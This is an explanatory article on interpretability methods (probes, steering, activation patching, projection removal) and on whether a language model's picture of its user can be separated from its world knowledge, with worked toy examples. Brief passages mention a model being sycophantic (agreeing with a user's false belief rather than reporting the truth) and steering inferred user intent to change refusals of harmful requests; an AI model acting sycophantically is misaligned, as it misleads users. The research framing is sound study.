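# Whether a language model's picture of its user can be separated from its picture of the world

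## How researchers read and change what a language model represents

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then trained further to reply to people's questions. A good reply depends on the subject and often on the person, since a child and a surgeon who ask about the same operation need different answers. While the model computes a reply, its internal numbers can carry information about both. The *user model* is the information about the person, including their inferred traits, beliefs, aims and mood. *World knowledge* is the information about facts that don't depend on who is asking. Whether researchers can tell the two apart inside a model is a question for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal calculations.

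Suppose a user types, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. How many people live in the capital?" The capital is Canberra, which has roughly half a million inhabitants, while Sydney has more than five million. The model may represent who is speaking (a tourist, a pupil doing homework), what that person believes (Sydney) and what is true (Canberra). The first two belong to its user model, and the third is world knowledge. A model that answers "more than five million" may have no usable information about Canberra, or may have it and still give the figure that fits the user's mistake. The reply is the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal representations to tell them apart.

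### From text to numbers

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of *layers*, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer updates every list. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

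The usual picture of that updating comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The activation at any layer is therefore a running sum, the *residual stream*, of the token's starting list and everything the layers have added so far:

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

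Here h₀ is the starting list, and a and m are the contributions of the two parts of each layer. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The first part, attention (a), moves information between tokens, always from earlier ones to later ones. The second part (m) works on each token's list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a good deal of factual recall seems to happen in this second part.

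At the token "Sydney", the starting list of numbers reflects little more than the name. By the question mark, attention may have brought in that someone made a claim about a capital, and other parts of the layers may have added that Australia's capital is Canberra. All of this is added into one list, which is why separating the model's picture of the user from its picture of the world is a problem. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

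The arithmetic below uses an activation made of two invented numbers. If the activation at the question mark starts at (1, 0), one layer adds (3, 1) and the next adds (1, 1), the result is (5, 2).

### Concepts as directions

A pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of ten thousand numbers is a point in a space with ten thousand dimensions. Most of the tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in that space, so that moving a point along the direction means more of the concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized a form of the hypothesis in which an activation is a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one feature and each x is that feature's current strength.

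In the toy example, let (1, 1) be the direction for "this user believes the capital is Sydney" and (1, −1) the direction for how formally the user writes. The vector (5, 2) equals 3.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1), so the belief has a strength of 3.5 and the formality has a strength of 1.5.

These directions are at right angles, so researchers can measure one without picking up the other. Real models may have more features than dimensions, in which case some directions must overlap. If one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), an activation with one unit of the second feature and none of the first still measures 0.6 along (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and they showed small networks packing five features into two dimensions when each feature was rarely active. With thousands of dimensions, any two directions can be close to a right angle, so the interference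 between them can be small, though not necessarily zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is a working hypothesis. Its strong version, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature that failed. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data.

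How researchers define a feature can matter as much as which model they study. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell whether a piece was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but it could tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. The same survey describes a result from Merullo and colleagues (2025) that is mildly encouraging for the present example. In two models, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. The difference tracked how often the pairs appeared together in the training data. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation, which seems about right.

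### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, four users might each send a message about Australia's capital, two writing that it is Sydney and two that it is Canberra.

| User's stated capital | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (5, 2) | +3.5 |
| Sydney | (3, 4) | +3.5 |
| Canberra | (1, −1) | −3.5 |
| Canberra | (−1, 1) | −3.5 |

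A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and then adds an offset. With weights (1, 1) and offset −3.5, the activation (5, 2) scores 5 + 2 − 3.5 = 3.5. A standard formula converts the score into a probability, here 97% for "Sydney" in the top two rows and 3% in the bottom two. Training adjusts the weights and the offset until the scores fit the labels. Researchers then judge the probe on messages that weren't used in training.

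High accuracy can mislead because a sufficiently flexible probe may fit patterns in noise. Researchers therefore sometimes train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. If the accuracy is 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, the probe provides very little evidence that the model represents what the real labels describe. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, for much the same reason.

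Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose the later layers of the toy model subtract the second number from the first, use the result to match the reply's tone to the user's, and don't use the sum of the two numbers. All four users would then get the same population figure in different tones. The probe would still sort them perfectly because it reads the sum, so the user's belief would be decodable even though the model didn't use it. To find out whether the model uses the belief, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the reply changes.

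### Steering

*Steering* adds a vector to activations while the model runs. Researchers often compute this vector by taking the mean activation over one set of messages and subtracting the mean over a contrasting set. The Sydney messages average (4, 3) and the Canberra messages average (0, 0), so the steering vector is v = (4, 3). The researcher then picks a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv. At α = 1, the Canberra activation (1, −1) becomes (5, 2), the same as the activation for a user who wrote Sydney. At α = ½, it becomes (3, 0.5), where the probe's score is zero.

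If the reply now changes to one that suits a user who believes the answer is Sydney, the vector has a causal effect. Some methods build the vector from a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition as the simpler and better-supported choice among the common methods.

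The vector's contents depend on the messages used to build it. The vector (4, 3) equals 3.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, −1), so it carries some formality along with the belief, because the two Sydney messages were slightly more formal on average. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format among the differences that can enter a vector this way. A more serious difference in the Sydney case is that every Sydney message contains a false statement and every Canberra message contains a true one. A vector built from them might represent a mistaken user, false text, or some mixture, and adding more messages of the same kind would not help. The probe has the same weakness because it learned from the same labels.

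The probe's weights (1, 1) and the steering vector (4, 3) also point in slightly different directions, though both came from the same four messages. A successful steering experiment shows that the added vector influences the model's behaviour, but not how. Barez and colleagues warn that the vector may act on several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a path the model does not ordinarily use.

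### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. They run the model on one, the source, and save its activations. They then run it on the other, the destination, overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and compare the output with what the model produces without the change. In the paper's example, the source is "The Louvre is in" and the destination is "The Colosseum is in", and researchers measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

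In this example, the source is a Sydney message at (3, 4) and the destination is a Canberra message at (1, −1). The simplest patch replaces (1, −1) with (3, 4), which also copies the source's formality. A narrower patch copies only the part along the probe's direction, (1, 1). The result, (4.5, 2.5), has the source's sum, 7, and the destination's difference, 2. Unlike steering, patching doesn't require researchers to choose a strength, because the model itself produced the copied amount.

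The direction of copying determines what the experiment can show. Suppose the model corrects users who name Sydney as Australia's capital, but not those who name Canberra. If copying an activation from the Sydney run into the Canberra run makes a correction appear, that activation was *sufficient* for the correction. If copying from the Canberra run into the Sydney run makes the correction disappear, the activation that was replaced was *necessary*. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary if two components each carry the belief and either is enough to produce the correction. Replacing one of them then leaves the correction in place, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the replaced component plays no part.

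Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the user's message changes both what the user believes and whether the text is true. Replacing "I think the capital is Sydney" with "My neighbour thinks the capital is Sydney" keeps the false claim but changes who believes it, so it comes much closer to isolating the model's representation of the user.

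### Projection removal

*Projection removal* deletes the part of an activation that lies along a given direction w. The formula is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where h·w multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and ‖w‖² is the same operation applied to w and itself. For h = (5, 2) and w = (1, 1), h·w is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2. Subtracting 3.5 × (1, 1) leaves (1.5, −1.5). The formality is untouched and the sum is now zero.

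Setting the component to zero is not necessarily neutral, though. Both Canberra messages already had a sum of zero, so after the removal the probe scores all four users at −3.5 and classes them all as believing in Canberra. Adding back the average amount, 1.75 × (1, 1), would put all four on the probe's borderline. For example, (5, 2) would become (3.25, 0.25). Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point about setting whole activations to zero, and think using the average is slightly more principled.

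If researchers delete a component at only one layer, a later layer can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes its chosen direction at all 80 layers of a model, and removes a random direction in the same way for comparison. In one half of the test, removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies but left the behaviour under study intact, which is good evidence that the effect of removing the chosen direction was specific to that direction.

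If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model was probably using something along that direction. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using the information through another direction or a backup component. Researchers can keep training new probes and removing what they find until no linear probe succeeds. But more complete deletion may damage more unrelated information, making it harder to tell which loss changed the output, a trade-off described in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024).

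### Decodable and used

In real models, the information a probe can read can differ from the information that drives the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They split each activation into many small features and ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both flipped 27%.

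So the probe was reading partly what the model used and partly something else, and the probe's weights alone did not show which was which. Lee and colleagues describe the distinction as two steps, from the input to the representation and from the representation to the output. Probes test the first step, while steering, patching and removal test the second.

A network can also use information that a probe barely detects. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers where patching the activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. So if a probe failed to find the Sydney user's belief at some layer, that belief could still be shaping the reply from there. The paper also found final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count accurately, although patching them had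 no effect on the answer.

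## What counts as the user, what counts as the world, and what separating them would mean

A researcher who trains a probe for the user model must first decide which labels describe the user. "Believes the capital is Sydney" clearly does. "Has a fever" and "lives in a country where this is legal" are harder to classify, and the researcher's choice can determine whether a model seems to represent the user and the world separately. The word "separate" is at least as ambiguous, since researchers use it for several properties and a model can have one without the others.

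### Where the idea came from

Dialogue systems had user models decades before large language models existed, and their programmers built the separation in. Wahlster and Kobsa's 1989 definition of a user model, quoted in Schreck's *User Modeling* (2003), required a system's assumptions about its user to be "separable by the system from the rest of the system's knowledge". A programmer could meet that requirement by storing the assumptions in their own data structure. Nobody assigns some of the numbers inside a language model to the user and others to the world, so any separation has to emerge from training.

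Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explained why a text predictor might form a picture of people. One author usually writes a whole document, so the beliefs expressed in the first half help to predict the second. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", a good predictor needs some idea of what else such a writer believes. Andreas claimed that models sometimes represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that those representations affect what the models write next. A toy experiment using an encyclopedia whose authors contradicted one another supported both claims. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, and setting the network's internal state to the average for one type made it write that type's propositions 89% of the time.

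Viégas and Wattenberg's *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) shifted attention from the people who wrote the training text to the person in the conversation. It proposed that chatbots display their picture of that person. The evidence that they have such a picture was slight. When replying in Portuguese, ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. Viégas and Wattenberg called the essay speculative and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a working prototype from their laboratory that covered four user attributes. Recent work such as *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) treats the user model as something researchers can overwrite as well as read.

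### What the model takes the user to be

Within the user model, traits are fairly lasting properties such as age, country and expertise. Beliefs are what the user thinks is true. Aims and mood are what the user wants, plans and feels during the conversation. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) divides this last group into desires, intentions and emotions, and defines beliefs as possibly correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Beliefs are harder to separate from the model's picture of the world than a trait like age, because a belief and a fact can be two answers to the same question, such as what the capital of Australia is.

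The user model is an estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose a retired nurse asks a simple question about blood pressure and the model takes her for someone with no medical training. The user model then contains "layperson", and that entry shapes the reply even though it is false. Viégas and Wattenberg also expected such estimates to be unstable, and thought a system might be confused about whether its user is an adult or a child. An estimate can also cover several possibilities, such as 70% adult and 30% child. *Mind Modeling* (2026) recommends that designers have their systems keep several rival explanations of a user's behaviour and revise them as evidence comes in.

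This affects how researchers should label their data. Labels that record users' real ages test how well the model guesses, so a low score could mean that the model has a clear but mistaken view. To measure that view, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* asks the model multiple-choice questions about the user and trains on the model's answers instead. The paper acknowledges that these answers may depend on how researchers ask the questions.

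World knowledge can also be wrong, as when a model tells every user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Andreas argued that when a network is trained on authors who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the network as a whole to believe anything, because the beliefs exist only for the particular people it models in context. That may well be right about the toy encyclopedia, but world knowledge doesn't require the model to believe anything. A network that gives every user the same correct population for Canberra carries information about Canberra.

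### Cases near the boundary

A nineteen-year-old asks, "Is it legal for me to buy beer?" The answer is yes in Germany and no in the United States. It depends on each country's law, which is world knowledge, and on the user's age and country, which belong to the user model. Users in Berlin and Boston should get different answers, but the model's information about German law should be the same for both. A researcher can check this by moving the user's details into the question, as in "Can a nineteen-year-old buy beer in Germany?", which has the same right answer for every user.

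A patient's symptoms are harder to place, because a fever is a fact about the user and also the main evidence for a diagnosis. Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, separated two roles that one person often fills. The patient is the person the system makes a decision about, and the agent is the person who operates the system. When a nurse types in a child's symptoms, these are different people, and the fever is clearly a fact about the child. If the child's father types instead, the diagnosis should stay the same, though the wording probably should not. When a patient types for herself, the fever is part of the user model, but deleting it would ruin the diagnosis, which still depends on it. In all these cases, what a fever with a stiff neck can indicate is world knowledge.

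Some users also appear in the training data. *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) describes an early form of this case, in which a Mr Jones asks a company database for his own bonus, which is on file. Wahlster denied that the system needs a user model to answer him correctly. Similarly, a famous novelist might ask a chatbot where she was born. Her birthplace is world knowledge, since a stranger who asked about her should get the same answer. The user model contributes only the information that the person typing is that novelist. This may be false even when the biography is accurate, because anyone can type her name.

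When the user is a private person, a model's picture of the user and its picture of the world can coincide. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) gives the example of asking which city a user moved to in 2019, when the answer exists only in that user's history. The information about the user is itself the answer, so there is nothing to separate.

Wahlster also discussed a user's false claim, in which an imagined pupil tells a geography tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California. The program should record that the pupil believes this, correct the pupil, and then replace the entry with one saying that the pupil believes the capital is Sacramento. The program's own entry for California never changes. A language model has no such labelled entries. Any information it has about the pupil's answer and the right answer may be in the same activation, and both answers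 are about California's capital. Of the four cases, this is the one where a researcher is most likely to confuse the model's picture of the user with its picture of the world.

### The objection that the user is part of the world

A user is part of the world, so there may be no boundary between a model's picture of its user and its picture of the world. Much of the literature treats the first as part of the second. Viégas and Wattenberg defined the user model as one element of a network's world model, and they kept that definition in an updated essay, *Dashboards for AI* (2025). *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists seven components of an AI agent's world model, and it puts the model of users in one and facts about the subject in another.

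The most convincing reply is to ask what should change when a different person asks the same question, rather than to sort facts by what they are about. *Who's Asking?* (2025) argues that phrasing and complexity may change to suit the asker, but the factual content should stay the same. By that rule, the novelist's birthplace should stay the same whoever asks, even though it is a fact about the user. The beer question needs a more refined rule. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which audits advice on quitting smoking, proposes a "factual floor", under which two users should get the same medical facts when the same guidance applies to both, and different facts when it doesn't. This rule is hard to apply. With the paper's own prompt, each of the six models mentioned prescription drugs to teenagers and to adults at rates within 10 percentage points of each other, although those drugs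 are suitable for adults and not for minors.

Deciding which answers should vary with the user is a normative judgment that depends on the system's purpose. In an older debate over whether a system's record of the conversation is part of its user model, Wahlster called the competing positions "primarily normative". For Sparck Jones, a user's political beliefs are relevant to the decision in a system that advises voters but not in one that teaches arithmetic. Experimenters therefore need to specify which answers should vary before they look at any activations.

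A network also may not be organized along a line that people drew for their own reasons. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) describes a representation of objects with one subspace for colour and another for position. It is disentangled if the chosen factors are colour and position, but entangled if horizontal and vertical position are meant to be separate factors. The objection is therefore right that no single natural boundary exists, but researchers can still choose a boundary and test whether a given network's representations follow it.

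### Five senses of "separate"

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) observes that "disentangled representation" has no widely agreed definition. At least five senses of the term matter for separating a model's picture of its user from its picture of the world.

| Sense | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separately readable | One probe recovers the user property and another recovers the fact | Try both probes on new conversations that break the usual pairing of user and fact |
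| Independent given the conversation | Once the conversation is known, neither property is evidence about the other | Check whether learning one for certain would change the probability of the other |
| Orthogonal | The two properties vary in subspaces at right angles | Measure the angle and compare it with the angle between random directions |
| Identifiable | The data allow only one split, apart from relabelling and rescaling | Look for a different split that fits equally well |
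| Separately editable | Changing one leaves the other alone, along with the answers that depend on it | Edit each in turn and measure the leakage |

A small example shows how these come apart. In conversations about many different claims, let u be 1 if the user believes the claim and 0 if not, and let w be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model's activation is

h = u × (1, 0) + w × (1, 1)

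A user who believes a false claim produces (1, 0), one who doubts a true claim produces (1, 1), and one who believes a true claim produces (2, 1). The second number is w, and the first minus the second is u. Linear probes can therefore read both properties perfectly, but the model fails the test of orthogonality because the two directions are 45 degrees apart. In the terms of *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), the code is explicit, meaning that a linear readout recovers each factor, but it isn't modular, because its first number carries information about both.

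The first test breaks up the pairing in the Sydney messages, where a mistaken user and a false statement always appeared together, to guard against confusing the two. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives another example of this problem. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

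Independence is a statement about probabilities, and where the model stores anything doesn't enter into it. With c for the conversation, it requires

P(u, w | c) = P(u | c) × P(w | c)

If a user claims to be a pharmacist and reports that a drug has been withdrawn, the report is more credible if the claim about the job is true. A model would therefore be right to treat the user's job and the drug's status as dependent, even if probes could read both. Variables can also be independent but hard for a probe to recover. Suppose u is 1 if the user believes a statement and 0 if they doubt it, w is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the two are independent. If the model keeps only their sum, a sum of 1 could mean a believed falsehood or a doubted truth, so a probe can't reliably recover either u or w.

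Correlation across many conversations is a weaker form of dependence. Doctors ask about drug interactions more often than other people do, but once the question has been asked, the asker's profession need not be evidence about whether the two drugs interact. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) uses a causal definition under which correlated features can still be disentangled. The paper tests for this by checking whether every value of one feature can occur with every value of the other.

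Right angles are less informative than they look, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even the directions for unrelated concepts are close to perpendicular. This is why the table includes a comparison. The angle also depends on how one measures it. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or skew the whole space at a model's last layer, compensate in the vectors for the output words, and leave every output probability unchanged. In the toy case, replacing (x, y) with (x − y, y) moves the two directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If those two versions count as the same representation, the angle between the directions has no fixed value. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

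Even if u and w are orthogonal, later layers can still combine them. Suppose a later layer applies the rule "agree if the user believes the claim, and otherwise report the truth". Editing u can then change the model's factual answer, so the model can be sycophantic even though the two directions are orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes steering along orthogonal directions without side effects as an ideal setting that depends on further assumptions.

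Whether two variables are identifiable depends on the data available. Suppose u and w are now continuous, independent of each other, stored in orthogonal directions, and distributed across conversations in identical bell curves. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives two mixtures of u and w that are also independent, orthogonal and bell-shaped. There is no way to tell from unlabelled activations which pair is the right one, so u and w are not identifiable from that data, even though they are independent and orthogonal. A few labels could be enough to identify them.

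Editing is the sense of separation that matters most to anyone who wants to correct a chatbot's picture of its user. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on the attributes of entities, tests whether interpretability methods can change one attribute without changing the others. Applied to users, this means an edit must have an effect and must also leave the model's beliefs about the world unchanged. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports a result relevant to the first requirement: changing a user's inferred intent changed whether models refused the same harmful request. The second requirement is harder to test because some beliefs about the world should depend on who the user is. If an edit convinces the model that the user really is a pharmacist, its confidence in the report about the drug ought to rise. That change would look like leakage but would be sound inference.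 A fair test needs facts on which the user's identity has no bearing, such as the capital of Australia.

### Which senses imply which

If the two directions are orthogonal, they are also readable, as long as nothing else in the activation overlaps them. The toy model shows that readable directions need not be orthogonal.

Properties that can be read separately can also be edited separately, in a limited sense. Unless two linear probes point along the same line, some vector raises one score and leaves the other unchanged. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) raises the score for the user's belief by one and doesn't change the score for truth, even though the probes are 45 degrees apart. If the later layers compute their answers from those same scores, the properties can be edited separately without being orthogonal. Otherwise, the edit changes only the probe score. Park and colleagues proved a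 stronger link between measuring a concept and changing it, using a measure of angle chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. As Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only the last layer, whereas much probing and steering happens in the middle of the network.

Whether being able to edit a model's picture of its user's belief means a probe can read it depends on the editing method. If copying a component from one run into another reliably carries over the first user's belief, the component must differ between believers and doubters, so some probe can read it, though perhaps not a linear one. Adding an artificial vector doesn't guarantee this, since it may work through a path the model doesn't ordinarily use.

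Identifiability implies readability when each activation determines the values of u and w. With noise, the data may determine both directions but still leave any one user's belief uncertain. Identifiability doesn't imply orthogonality, because labelled examples could identify the two slanted directions of the toy model. It also doesn't determine what later layers do with either property.

Independence neither implies the other four nor follows from any of them, but it does allow a model to store u and w separately without losing information. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compare a joint representation, which tracks the probability of every combination of factors, with a factored one, which tracks each factor in its own orthogonal subspace. For u and w, the joint version needs three numbers, because the four probabilities must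 add up to 1, and the factored version needs two. If u and w are independent given the conversation, those two numbers determine all four probabilities. If they are dependent, the factored version loses the connection between them. A model that puts 50% on each property then looks the same whether it treats them as unrelated or as always occurring together. The small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained favoured the factored form early in training even where it made their predictions worse, so finding the user and the facts in orthogonal subspaces wouldn't show that the two are independent.

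## Why evidence about the user is also evidence about the world

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a certain wild mushroom is poisonous. Before the claim, the chatbot gives even odds that the user is a mushroom expert rather than a novice, and even odds that the mushroom is poisonous. The two questions are independent then, because a mushroom is no more likely to be poisonous when an expert is typing. After the claim, anything the chatbot learns about the mushroom is also information about the user. "Separate" here means independent given the conversation.

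### One remark, worked through

Suppose an expert would make a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, while a novice, who is guessing, would make it with probability 0.5 either way. Before the user makes the claim, the four combinations of expert or novice and true or false each have a probability of 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies each one by the chance that such a user would make the claim. This gives 0.225 for an expert and a true claim, 0.025 for an expert and a false claim, and 0.125 for a novice in either case. These four numbers add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the updated probabilities, which are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25.

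| After the remark | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Novice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The claim is now 70% likely. The chance that the user is an expert is still 50%, because experts and novices were equally likely to say this. If a field guide then shows that the mushroom is harmless, only the "false" column remains. The expert's share of that column is 0.05 out of 0.30, so the chance that the user is an expert falls to about 17%. If the guide had confirmed the claim, that chance would have risen to 64%. Learning about the user also changes how likely the claim is to be true, which rises from 70% to 90% if the user turns out to be an expert and falls back to 50% if they turn out to be a novice.

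Suppose a model keeps only the totals, "expert: 50%" and "true: 70%", in two separate records. Both figures are correct, but nothing in the records links the mushroom to the user. When the field guide refutes the claim, "expert" therefore stays at 50% instead of dropping to 17%. If the same user then makes a similar claim about a second mushroom, the model will give it a probability of 70% when it should be 57%.

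Information theory puts a size on what the separate records leave out. The mutual information between the user's expertise u and the truth of the claim w is

I = Σ P(u, w) log₂ [P(u, w) / (P(u) P(w))] ≈ 0.15 bits

where the sum runs over the four cells of the table. Uncertainty about a fair coin is one bit, and so is the uncertainty here about whether the user is an expert. Learning whether the claim is true would remove about 15% of it on average. The loss would be 0.31 bits if experts were never wrong, and zero if they were no better than novices.

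### Two causes of one remark

The remark links the two questions because it depended on both the user's expertise and whether the mushroom was poisonous. Researchers who study testimony have analysed this structure for years. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. The mushroom case is the same model, except that experts are occasionally wrong. In this model, an implausible claim makes the person who makes it less likely to be reliable. If the chatbot had initially been only 10% confident that the mushroom was poisonous, the remark alone would have cut the chance that the user is an expert from 50% to 26%.

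People reason roughly this way. Collins and colleagues showed volunteers claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" and attributed them either to a clinical nurse specialist or to a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, hearing a claim from a reliable source raised belief in it by about 1.8 points. An expected claim raised the source's rating by about half a point, and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1. When Collins and colleagues repeated the study with a different group, they found the rise again, but the fall was too small to be sure of. People believed claims less after hearing them from unreliable sources, as if those sources were wrong more often than right, which doesn't fit the coin-flipping model. A novice who repeats a popular myth about mushrooms would be such a source, and the novice's remarks would still link what a model believes about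 the user to what it believes about mushrooms.

In the best-known version of this pattern, either of two causes could explain a message, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. Suppose a student writes that a worked solution in a textbook doesn't add up. There is a 10% chance of a misprint and, independently, a 30% chance that the student is confused, and the student complains exactly when at least one of these is true. After the complaint, the chance that the student is confused is 81%. If the chatbot then finds a misprint, that chance drops back to 30%, because the misprint is enough to explain the complaint. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The link in the mushroom case arises in the same way but has the opposite sign, because a true claim makes expertise more likely.

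Language models can do this kind of reasoning when a prompt sets it up. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) gave more than 20 models short stories in which two independent causes could each produce an effect. It measured explaining away as the drop in one cause's probability when the other is present rather than absent, given that the effect occurred. For the textbook, the drop would be 100% − 30%, or 0.7. The 48 undergraduates tested for comparison scored about 0.1, and most of the models scored much higher. Adding irrelevant text to the prompts weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. An earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), found more mixed results. Language models' answers correlated with those of a fitted causal model at 0.56 to 0.88, compared with about 0.77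 for people.

These results are only limited evidence about user models. Dettki and colleagues used stories about the economy, the weather and society that stated what causes what, whereas a chatbot talking to a confused student has to work out for itself that confusion and a misprint are rival explanations. The stories also left out the base rates, so there was no correct score, and more explaining away isn't automatically better. The tests looked only at answers, so they don't show whether a model stores the link or works it out when someone asks.

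### When separate records lose nothing

Some messages carry evidence about both the user and the world without making beliefs about one depend on the other. Suppose the user writes in technical language, as 80% of experts and 20% of novices would, and pastes in a laboratory test result. Whoever sends it in, the test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the mushroom is poisonous and 0.1 if it is harmless. The test comes out positive. The probability of the message is then a factor that depends only on the user times a factor that depends only on the mushroom. An expert would send it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the mushroom is poisonous and 0.08 if it is harmless. For a novice, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.02. Afterwards the user is 80% likely to be an expert whether or not the mushroom is poisonous, so separate records of the user and the mushroom are enough.

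Shai and colleagues turned this into a general condition on whatever process generates a text. In their framework the process has several parts, or factors, each with hidden states of its own. For every token x there is a table T⁽ˣ⁾ with the probability of producing that token while moving from one combination of hidden states to another. The factors are *conditionally independent* if, for every token, the big table is a product of small ones:

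T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry in the big table is the product of one entry from each small table. In a two-by-two table of such products, multiplying the entries along one diagonal gives the same result as multiplying along the other. The technical message passes this test, but the bare claim about the mushroom fails it because its diagonals give 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

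If the condition holds and beliefs about the factors start out independent, they stay independent after every token. Shai and colleagues prove that a factored representation then loses no information. A linear map converts the joint probabilities into separate probabilities for each factor, and this map can be reversed exactly. The condition allows one factor to influence another through the tokens the model sees, and rules out only links that remain once those tokens are known.

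A factored representation needs far fewer dimensions than a joint one. For N factors with d hidden states each, a joint representation needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions, and a factored one needs N(d − 1). That is 242 dimensions against 10 for five factors with three states each, and 1,048,575 against 20 for twenty yes-or-no properties of users and facts. No model has a million activation dimensions available for twenty properties, so there is strong pressure to factor even when doing so loses information.

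When the condition fails, a model that represents the factors separately loses the *total correlation* among them, which for two factors is the mutual information computed above. Shai and colleagues show that, by the standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the best independent approximation to any joint belief is the product of its totals. So in the mushroom case, a model restricted to two separate numbers can't do better than 50% and 70%, and it loses at least 0.15 bits.

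### What small networks learned

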